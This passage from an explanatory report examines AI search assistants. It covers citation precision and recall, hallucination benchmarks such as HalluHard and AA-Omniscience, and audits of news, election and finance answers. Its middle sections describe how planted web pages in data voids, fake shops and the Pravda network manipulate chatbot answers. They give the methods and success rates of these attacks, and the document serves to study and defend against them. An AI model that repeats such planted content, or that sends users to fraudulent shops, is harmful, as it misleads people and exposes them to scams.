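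Multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results gives 0.495 for 1986 and 0.343 for 1987. If the newspaper and the blog swap weights, 1986 falls to 0.405 and 1987 rises to 0.432, so the wrong year becomes the more likely answer although the documents are the same. Training favours the kinds of passages that have led to right answers before, but the formula has no term for whether this particular passage is true.

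The formula describes a single search, after which the model processes each passage separately. Current assistants usually put the passages together in one input. The model can then compare them, but there is no longer a weight that shows how much each one contributed.

Many assistants also search repeatedly. Companies seldom publish the details, but Fan and colleagues describe one such program, built to check other models' claims. A language model writes a query, receives five candidate sources and outputs a decision on whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, the model rewrites the query and searches again, up to five times in all. In each round the program typically downloads up to two web pages and one PDF in full, then keeps only the most relevant blocks of text, at most about 1,500 words. A second search can make up for a badly worded first query, but the model also decides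 when to stop, and it can stop too early.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes deep research agents, which plan work in several steps, search the literature, use tools and write whole reports. In some of these systems, one agent works from notes that another has prepared, so it can mistake an error in those notes for evidence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) proposes a way to find where such errors began. The method collects everything an agent received, possibly from many web searches, and everything the agent wrote. It treats the inputs as correct and checks whether the output follows from them and carries the matching citations. If an error appears in the output but not in the inputs, that agent must have introduced it.

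*From Fluent to Verifiable* argues that developers should design these agents to link every key claim to its own evidence and to show contradictions between sources. That seems right for short answers too. Telling the user "Wikipedia gives both 1986 and 1987" would have been more useful than picking 1987.

### Citation precision and citation recall

The formula produces an answer but no citation, so developers have to add a citation step. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) describes two approaches. Some researchers train a model to supply sources for its answer. Others let the model write first, then search for evidence and revise the text to fit it. With the second approach, the cited page may not be the source of the statement.

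Liu and colleagues also defined two measures that later work has used. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the statements they accompany. They count every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

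For example, an invented answer about the Marley museum might cite three invented pages, A, B and C:

| Sentence | Citations | Contents of the cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| The museum is in Kingston and opened in May 1986. | A, B | A gives only the place, B only the date |
| It opened on the fifth anniversary of Marley's death. | B, C | B confirms this, C is a photo album |
| The building used to be Marley's home. | none | |
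| It is open every day. | A | A has no opening hours |

The citations fully support the first two of the four sentences, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the five citations count (A and B for the place and date, and B for the anniversary), so precision is 3/5, or 60%. The sentence about Marley's home lowers recall even though it is true.

Liu and colleagues used these measures in an early audit of four search products: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They put 1,450 questions to each in February and March 2023, and 34 trained raters judged the results. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%, but the products differed widely. Perplexity had the highest recall at 68.7%, compared with 11.1% for YouChat, and Bing Chat had the highest precision at 89.5%.

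Recall also varied with the type of question. It averaged 63.4% on Google queries that had a short answer in Wikipedia and 44.3% on essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Liu and colleagues suspect that the systems produce unsupported statements when a search finds no direct answer. Systems can reliably get high precision by copying from their sources, but this doesn't always help the user. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution and cited them accurately.

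Citations in medical answers were no better in 2026. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 AI Overviews on medical questions, which contained 24,060 statements. It could score 12,175 statements that had citations, and the cited pages supported 47.1% of them. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Citation recall would count those as failures too, which lowers the supported share to about a third. This doesn't prove that citations have got worse since 2023, because the questions were all medical and the judge was HallOumi, a checking model made by Oumi, rather than human raters.

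More capable models don't necessarily cite sources better. Oumi found that Google's move from Gemini 2 to the more powerful Gemini 3 made AI Overviews more accurate, but their correct answers were less often supported by the pages they cited. One possible reason is that a stronger model can get more answers right from memory, whatever the retrieved pages contain.

Neither measure would detect whether a cited page was itself written by a machine. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran the pages that four AI search engines cited through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. Pangram classed about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated, with the highest share for questions about the environment. Detectors make mistakes, so the figure is approximate. A machine-written page can satisfy citation precision by supporting the claim, but a reader who opens it gets another model's output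 instead of independent evidence.

### Does search reduce hallucination?

Retrieval makes answers to short factual questions more accurate. Lewis and colleagues had people compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, one written by their retrieval system and one by a similar model without retrieval. The evaluators judged the retrieval system's clue more factual in 42.7% of cases and the other model's in 7.1%. More recently, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own tests, whereas Oumi found errors in 9% of the AI Overviews built on it.

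Fan and colleagues wanted a harder test, partly because search had brought SimpleQA scores close to the maximum. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model, acting as the user, writes two follow-up questions, making three turns per conversation. The model being tested must cite a source for its factual claims, except in programming. The checking program takes up to five claims from each answer and looks for the cited source and for the claim within it. In programming answers, it looks for software packages and functions that don't exist, and a single one fails the whole answer.

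The table gives the percentage of claims that failed (of answers, for programming). "Opus" is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and "GPT" is OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking.

| Subject | Opus, no search | Opus, search | GPT, no search | GPT, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
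| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT. Results were slightly worse with search in two cells, but these differences are too small to mean much. They are smaller than the variation in GPT-5.2's legal score without search, which ranged from 25.7% to 33.5% depending on how long the model reasoned.

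Fan and colleagues call all these failures hallucinations, but their definition differs from the usual one. A claim fails if its source doesn't exist or doesn't contain it, so a true claim with the wrong reference counts as a hallucination. This definition especially penalizes models without search, because they have to produce references from memory. The table therefore shows how often references failed to support claims, and the share of claims that were false is probably lower. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better, since the average hallucination rate without search dropped from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2.

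With search, the models nearly always cited real works, but those works often did not support the claims attributed to them. On the research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT. Even with search, the cited source did not support the content of 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT's. For instance, one answer cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

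Fan and colleagues think the sources' format explains part of this. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. GPT cited research papers more often, while Opus relied more on encyclopedias, so its lower rate may partly reflect its choice of easier sources. The checking program is also imperfect. On a sample of just over 120 claims, it agreed with human judges 97% of the time about references but only 87.9% of the time about content.

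When the models had to cite sources, failures became more common in later turns of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again. Each answer becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model can repeat an invented reference as if it were established. But in programming the failure rate fell in later turns, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

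### Links and trust

A footnote in a book or article usually means that the writer has looked at the source and risks embarrassment if it doesn't support the claim. Readers may expect the same of a chatbot's links, although the chatbot runs no such risk. They can't tell from the link alone whether the page supports the answer.

Liu and colleagues describe a search engine that was asked about the James Webb Space Telescope's latest discoveries. It answered that Webb had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star, and cited a NASA page headed "NASA's Webb Confirms Its First Exoplanet". The page did not support the claim, because confirming that a planet exists is different from taking the first picture of one. The page is genuine, on the right subject and from an excellent authority, and someone who has to ask about Webb's discoveries is unlikely to notice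 the mismatch.

A link is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers have links more often than wrong ones do. When an assistant attaches links to nearly every answer, a link is almost no evidence of accuracy. The kind of site cited may also be a weak clue. In Oumi's test, AI Overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time when they were accurate and 7% when they were not. If those are shares of answers, and 90% of answers are right, an answer that cites Facebook has about a 13% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for answers in general.

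Liu and colleagues found some indirect evidence that readers miss the difference between supported and unsupported answers. Their raters scored each answer for usefulness before judging its citations. Bing Chat, whose citations were the most precise, got the lowest usefulness score, and YouChat, whose citations were the least precise, got the highest. The correlation between citation precision and usefulness was −0.96, but it rests on the averages of only four products, whose usefulness scores all fell between 4.34 and 4.62 on a five-point scale. The study also didn't vary the links while keeping the answers the same, so it can't show that links caused anyone's trust. It does show that unsupported answers can look at least as helpful as supported ones.

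Checking the links takes time. Liu's raters needed about four minutes to judge an answer that had citations. For the research questions in HalluHard, two postgraduates took around ten hours to check the claims in ten answers, because they had to understand the papers first.

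## How published pages are used to manipulate answers

An answer can be false even when it links to a real page that supports it, because someone may have published the page to produce that answer. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tried this by publishing a post titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. The post described an invented championship in South Dakota and ranked ten contestants, with Germain first. A day later, he asked Google about hot-dog-eating tech journalists. The Star reports that Google put him at the top and cited his win in South Dakota.

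Germain recalled in Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT had repeated the story too. He had also written a post about traffic officers who were talented at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them, Google's summary included praise for Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, an officer Germain had made up.

Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, replied that its AI features use the same ranking and spam protections as its search engine, and that most of these examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". He is right about the hot dog example. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's own search data shows a flat line for the topic. But rare questions can still matter a great deal to the people who ask them. Germain also found that an answer about a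 medical product relied on a fake study the company had put online.

### Why a single page can be enough

A search ranks the pages that match a question, so a planted page only has to outrank the other matches. A hoax about Plato would compete with many pages that agree with each other, but Germain's post about an invented event had no competition. Researchers call this lack of other relevant pages a data void, a term Golebiewski and boyd introduced in work on search engines. The model's training is little help here, because the training text has nothing about the invented event either.

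Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, measured how often chatbots repeat claims planted on a web page. They made up 56 harmless claims about business, health, law, politics and technology. One was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing on each subject, published one page on each, and then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted content appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always with a link.

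For the 41 pages on sites that search engines could find fairly easily, the figure was 42.3%. Assuming every subject got the same number of questions, the other 15 pages hardly ever appeared, so getting a page into a search index is still difficult. One of the 56 pages attached a silly claim about an acrylic-nails company to a heavily covered story, the Epstein files, and succeeded only 11.1% of the time. One page is weak evidence, but the result is what the data-void explanation predicts.

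These percentages apply to questions that already contain the odd claim or phrase. Guerra and colleagues assume that someone has already planted it in the asker's mind, for instance by praising a nonexistent supplement on a parents' forum and urging people to look it up. People who look it up feel they are doing their own research. Asking in a sceptical tone reduced the success rate only slightly, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

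Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) got a similar result with ten Chinese and English-language services in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. Eight cited an invented concept within seven days of its publication. The researchers also paid a marketing firm $14 to publicise a made-up research topic, and one service cited the firm's posts within an hour. They made only one such purchase and do not claim that anyone can reliably change any answer.

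A false claim may also benefit from being published first. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival claim to the hot-dog title, based on a later contest in Paris, but the AI still named Germain as champion. Germain guesses that his BBC article and several blog posts had strengthened his claim by repeating it. If so, the BBC article helped the hoax even though it said the championship was invented.

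### Fake shops

A fake shop in a chatbot's answer can do more harm than a false hot-dog ranking, because it can take a customer's card details. In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, asked three chatbots about buying from some 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026), citing The Verge's report of the study, reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away.

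Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. About 9% contained a risky site, and roughly one in twenty recommended one. Questions about international delivery and regional websites had the highest rate of risky sites, 16%, and the chatbots sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy store and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands, which again fits the idea that planted or dubious pages do best where they have little competition.

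Podqi sells protection against this problem, so it benefits from finding a lot of it. It also defined risky sites broadly, including not only impostors and suspected sellers of counterfeits but also abandoned web addresses that a scammer might take over later. The figures therefore don't show how many site owners set out to influence chatbots, or how many shoppers lost money. They may also become outdated quickly, since the share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds, both in September.

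Chatbots sometimes link to fraudulent sites. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported that ChatGPT had linked to cloned versions of the retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026) describes how the clones offered discounts of up to 80%, took customers' payment details and delivered nothing. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone might have deliberately "poisoned" the model's data. That is possible, but sites that scammers created only to appear in ordinary search results could also end up in ChatGPT's answers.

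### Propaganda written for chatbots

The best-known case of suspected state manipulation is the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media, officials and influencers, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of their answers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, calls the tactic "LLM grooming".

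Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted this figure, objecting that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had chosen obscure ones, and had counted answers that mentioned a false claim in order to debunk it. In their own test, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, repeating each one from Manchester and Bern to get 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the disinformation. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support a false claim.

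The 34 answers with Pravda links were all responses to narrow questions. NewsGuard's set produced 14 of them, and the other 20 came from questions the researchers had based on details found only in Pravda stories. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, the links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions, including those about widely debunked claims. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because there was nothing better to cite.

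The findings of Alyukov and colleagues are good evidence that millions of articles had not changed answers on well-covered subjects. They are weaker evidence against manipulation in general, because filling a data void is also a way to manipulate answers, as Guerra and colleagues showed a year later. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially. Their stronger point is that this would affect few users, since ordinary users seldom ask about an obscure claim in the words of the site that invented it. However, their sample was small, and 13.5% of Gemini's answers supported disinformation.

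A newer test also found that chatbots resisted most state propaganda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions presented the false story as true, including one about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six popular chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed the monastery. These results are not evidence of steady improvement since 2025, because the questions and the marking differed.

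Propaganda can also enter a model through its training text. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects these pages to skew future models, but it could not test this because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1, was trained on text collected before most of them existed.

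It did find that Llama could complete an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. But nearly 10,000 archived pages from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, left no detectable trace in the same model. A page in the archive may therefore not reach a model, since developers filter and deduplicate what they take from it.

The greater influence may come from ordinary state media in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text in a large collection of web text for training models. NPR describes a study in Nature in which chatbots gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. A government that controls most of the news in a language can have this effect without trying to influence chatbots.

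### Comparison with ordinary search results

People have manipulated search engines for as long as it has been profitable, and data voids affected search engines before they affected chatbots. The two differ mainly in what the reader sees. Someone who reads on Germain's website that he is the champion may suspect bias, as he pointed out. Guerra and colleagues add that a results page full of blogs and fringe forums shows the reader that good sources are scarce, whereas a composed answer hides this. Their argument is plausible, but they tested chatbots and not readers, so they did not measure how many more people a composed answer would fool.

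NPR's test provides some evidence to the contrary. Chatbots left false stories entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the short AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

The comparison is lenient to both search engines and chatbots. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so it could pass with one accurate link near the bottom. A chatbot could avoid a complete failure with a late caveat. Meta AI, for instance, treated a fake report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as a real magazine story and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

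Chatbots probably did well on NPR's stories because they could find published corrections. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found him a debunking that existed only in Turkish, which few people would have found with an English search. When nobody has written a correction, a chatbot loses this advantage, and its reader still sees less of the sources than someone looking at a list of search results. Chatbots may therefore be safer than ordinary search for famous falsehoods but riskier for obscure ones, although no experiment has yet compared the two on both kinds.

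### Defences and how well they work

Ranking sources by reputation stops some planted pages from being cited. In one of the Fudan experiments, 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week. But a reputable site may let almost anyone post. Each service drew between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations from 20 sites. Of the 22 publishing platforms the researchers examined, 15 had low or medium barriers for newcomers.

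Google's AI products seem to choose sources differently from its ordinary search, even if they share protections against manipulation. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) compared them on 11,500 queries and found that ordinary search drew more often on popular websites and on government and educational institutions.

Adriance said that Google's spam protections block the "overwhelming majority" of spam from its results, but he gave no figure. A spam filter would have had little basis for blocking Germain's post, a single article by a real journalist on his own website. Blocking a list of known sites is more certain, and DFRLab considers it workable for systems that search the web. But someone has to identify the sites first, and blocking them later does not remove what a model has already learned from them. DFRLab therefore recommends filtering the archives used for training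 before a model learns from them.

A system could also require several independent sources before it states something as fact. If one site in ten carries a certain falsehood, two sites that researched it independently would both carry it about one time in a hundred, but if the second copied the first, the chance is still one in ten. Counting links therefore does little against a network of 150 sites that republish the same material. Lawfare describes how stories from an operation called Storm-1516 pass through so many outlets that they eventually reach search results. Current systems may make the problem worse, since *Synthetic Sources?* suggests that they favour the number and range of sources over their quality. Requiring real independence would have stopped the hot-dog answer, but it would also block true answers that only one good source supports.

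Telling a model which source to distrust is not enough either. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable source and told them to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. None of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept the unreliable source's content out completely.

Warnings are still uncommon. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited planted content carried one. Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines show a banner when a query falls into a data void and pass the warning on to the chatbot. Some search engines already show such banners, but inconsistently.

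Chatbots could also decline more questions. In 2024 most of them declined many questions about news and politics, but a year later they answered every question in NewsGuard's test. Over that year the share of answers with false information rose from 18% to 35%, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The chatbots had also gained web search, so the rise can't be attributed to fewer refusals alone.

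Giving a model better sources may help more than improving the model. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, summarises a study led by Matthew DeVerna, which found that models checked facts poorly even with web search but improved when given carefully selected evidence. Selecting that evidence is hardest for obscure subjects, where planted pages are most effective. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to publish reliable pages on such subjects before anyone else fills the gap.

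## How often the answers are wrong

Invented facts, failed searches and planted pages all make wrong answers more likely, and readers need to know roughly how likely to decide whether checking is worth the effort. Researchers have measured this many times, and the error rates they published in 2025 and 2026 range from about 2% to 90%. Most of these figures are fair measurements, but they differ because the researchers asked different questions, counted different things as failures and divided by different totals.

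### Nine right answers in ten

The best-known figure for Google's AI Overviews comes from a test that Oumi ran for the New York Times. Oumi made 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026. The Star reports that 85% of the answers were right in October, when a model called Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and 91% in February, after Google moved to Gemini 3. Luck would shift either figure by only about one percentage point with this many questions, so the improvement on these questions is real.

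Over the same months, the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to 40% (0.91 × 0.44).

Adriance, the Google spokesperson, said the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA, which OpenAI built, contains incorrect information and that its questions do not reflect what people search for. Mistakes in the answer key usually cause a correct answer to count as an error, so the true accuracy may be somewhat above 91%. But Oumi used the same benchmark in both rounds, so a faulty key doesn't explain the rise. Some answers were also clearly wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an answer that named the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, as the Neuse River instead of the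 Little River, even though Google had found the right tourism website.

Adriance's complaint about the choice of questions is stronger. The Decoder explains that SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model got wrong in a preliminary test, so they are harder than most, which suggests that the error rate on everyday searches is below 9%. But its makers intended it for models without internet access, and a short question with one documented answer is about the easiest kind to look up, so the error rate could be higher for questions with longer or less settled answers.

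Oumi also multiplied its error rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour (about 51 million at a 9% error rate). This assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question, but many people type a website's name into Google just to reach the site.

Oumi's checking program, HallOumi, marked the answers because marking thousands by hand would have taken too long. Marking errors distort a low error rate more than a high one. In an invented example, 7% of answers are wrong, and the program misjudges 3% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones. Out of every hundred answers, it marks 6.8 of the 7 wrong ones and 2.8 of the 93 right ones as wrong. It reports an error rate of 9.6%, but nearly three in ten of the answers it marks as wrong are right. Deciding whether a page supports an answer is also harder than comparing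 a date with an answer key, so the figures for unsupported answers are less certain than those for accuracy.

### What a hallucination rate measures

Oumi's test gave a system one score, for accuracy, while AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives a model three, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy ones, so that only an expert would be likely to know the answers. Models have to answer from memory and are told to answer only if they are confident.

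One question asks for the heating value of a ton of coal coke, in million Btu to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partly right, 28.0 is wrong, and a model can also decline to answer. Another model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, does the marking. If N is the number of questions, R the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones, the three scores are:

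accuracy = R / N

net score = 100 × (R − W) / N

hallucination rate = W / (N − R)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not get right. The others in that total are questions it answered partly right or did not answer.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for a version introduced in October 2026, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered wrongly, so Fable got 12% wrong. Of every 100 questions, it answered 79 rightly and 12 wrongly, which means about 13% of those 91 answers were wrong. Its hallucination rate is much higher, at about 57%, because it is the 12 wrong answers divided by the 21 questions Fable failed to get right. (The published figures are rounded, so the exact rate could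 be anywhere between 51% and 63%.) A person who saw only the hallucination rate might think that more than half of Fable's answers were false.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its accuracy was at most about 65%, because with so few wrong answers, a higher accuracy would have given it a net score above 64 and a place in the top three, and Fable took all three places at different settings. The table shows the results per hundred questions and uses this upper limit for Carbon's accuracy. The last column leaves out partly right answers.

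| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, at most | 65 | 1.4 | 33.6 | 64 | 4% | 2% |
| A model that always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | – |

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. If it subtracted more than about 1.3 points, Carbon would score higher than Fable in this table. If Carbon's accuracy were only 40%, that would take a deduction of about four points. Fable is the better choice for a pub quiz, but Carbon may be better for a drug dose if the person can find the dose elsewhere when Carbon does not answer.

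A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much either, because a model can get one by declining to answer nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third on that list, with 8%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their net score. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

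Models did badly in 2025, when only three had a positive net score and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it must have answered about half of them wrongly. Fable's 67 is not strictly comparable with the 2025 scores, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. But dropping them lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores. The improvement does not seem to come from memorising the questions that Artificial Analysis has published, because scores on the published and secret questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

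Fable's 12% still doesn't measure how often its ordinary answers are wrong. That rate could be lower, because most people ask easier questions and many products search before they answer, or higher, because people seldom tell a chatbot that they would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

### Easy questions asked many times

Results on expert questions don't show whether models are reliable on simple ones. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 prompts that most people can solve in about a minute. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that keep the task but change details such as names,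 layout or the order of clauses.

Each of 18 models tried every prompt six times, without search or other tools. The researchers then estimated the chance that a model would get all four prompts in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. This standard is severe. If a model gives one wrong answer in its six tries at one prompt and none on the other three prompts, its score for the family falls from 1 to 1/3, because only a third of the ways to pick four tries from the six leave out the wrong answer.

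The same model can look nearly perfect or quite unreliable on the same easy prompts, depending on the score used. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of single tries right and 92.4% of families right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 percentage points on single tries but by 29.4 points on families, at 63.0%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest family score, 18.6%, although it got at least one of the 16 answers right in nearly 99% of families.

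If Astra's errors were random across prompts, it would give 16 right answers in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the 16th power). It did better because its errors cluster on a few prompts, which it gets wrong nearly every time, so asking it the same question again would seldom expose a mistake. Repeating a question would expose more of Flash-Lite's mistakes, since it got 83.6% of prompts right at least once in four tries but only 52.6% right all four times. Asking a different chatbot may not help with the hardest prompts, because 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial puzzle.

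Visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points, made up 73% of wrong answers. The top nine models answered 83% to 97% of the text-only families correctly every time, compared with 64% to 89% of those with pictures. In another 8% of wrong answers, a model solved the well-known version of a riddle and missed the altered detail, or accepted a false premise, much as Hu and colleagues found with Einstein. A language model classified the errors, and a second model gave the same classification in 84% of cases.

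Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of several models had failed it, so error rates on everyday easy questions are probably lower. Four people also tried each original prompt with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and they were right 90.8% of the time on the prompts in the final set. That is below Astra's single-try score, even though the researchers had removed every prompt that two or more of the four people got wrong.

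People and models also struggled with different tasks. Across 19 types of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, and found it easy to count objects, which the models often got wrong. People who choose which answers to check based on how hard the questions seem to them may therefore check the wrong ones.

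### Audits of news, elections and money

Short questions with one right answer are easy to mark, but people also ask chatbots about the news, voting rules and their pensions. Several organisations have tested chatbots on such questions, usually by judging the whole reply.

In the summer of 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* lists the criteria, which included accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. According to a toolkit from the BBC and the EBU, 45% of the answers had a significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user.

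In February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and James Zou wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC reports published the same day, in six regional services and languages, and put them to six chatbots. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right and that about 12% of all answers were wrong (1,497 of 12,600).

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online disinformation, tested six models on questions about American elections. Each model answered 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voters' questions, and the other five contained a false or misleading claim. The study's headline figure, that 29% of answers were flawed, covers only the 900 answers to the ordinary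 questions in English. A company called Forum AI found that four chatbots' answers about elections failed 90% of the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff assess repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

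*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a personal finance test by Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advisers. Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each, and judged that the 17 models still in service failed 57% of the time. Saturn has an interest in finding faults because its customers compete with chatbots for people who want advice.

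| Source | Subject and date | Answers judged | What counted as a failure | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC/EBU | News, summer 2025 | Over 3,000 | An issue that could materially mislead | 45% |
| Stanford HAI | News, February 2026 | 12,600 | The wrong option in a multiple-choice question | 12% |
| Bloomberg Government | US elections, May 2026 | Part of a test with over 3,100 questions | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
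| de la Fuente and colleagues | US elections, June 2026 | 900 in English | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| Full Fact | UK civic questions, 2026 | Repeated answers to 22 questions | Weakness on any of five criteria | Mixed |
| Randall | Personal finance, September 2026 | Over 10,000 | Any required item missing or wrong | 57% |

### False answers and incomplete ones

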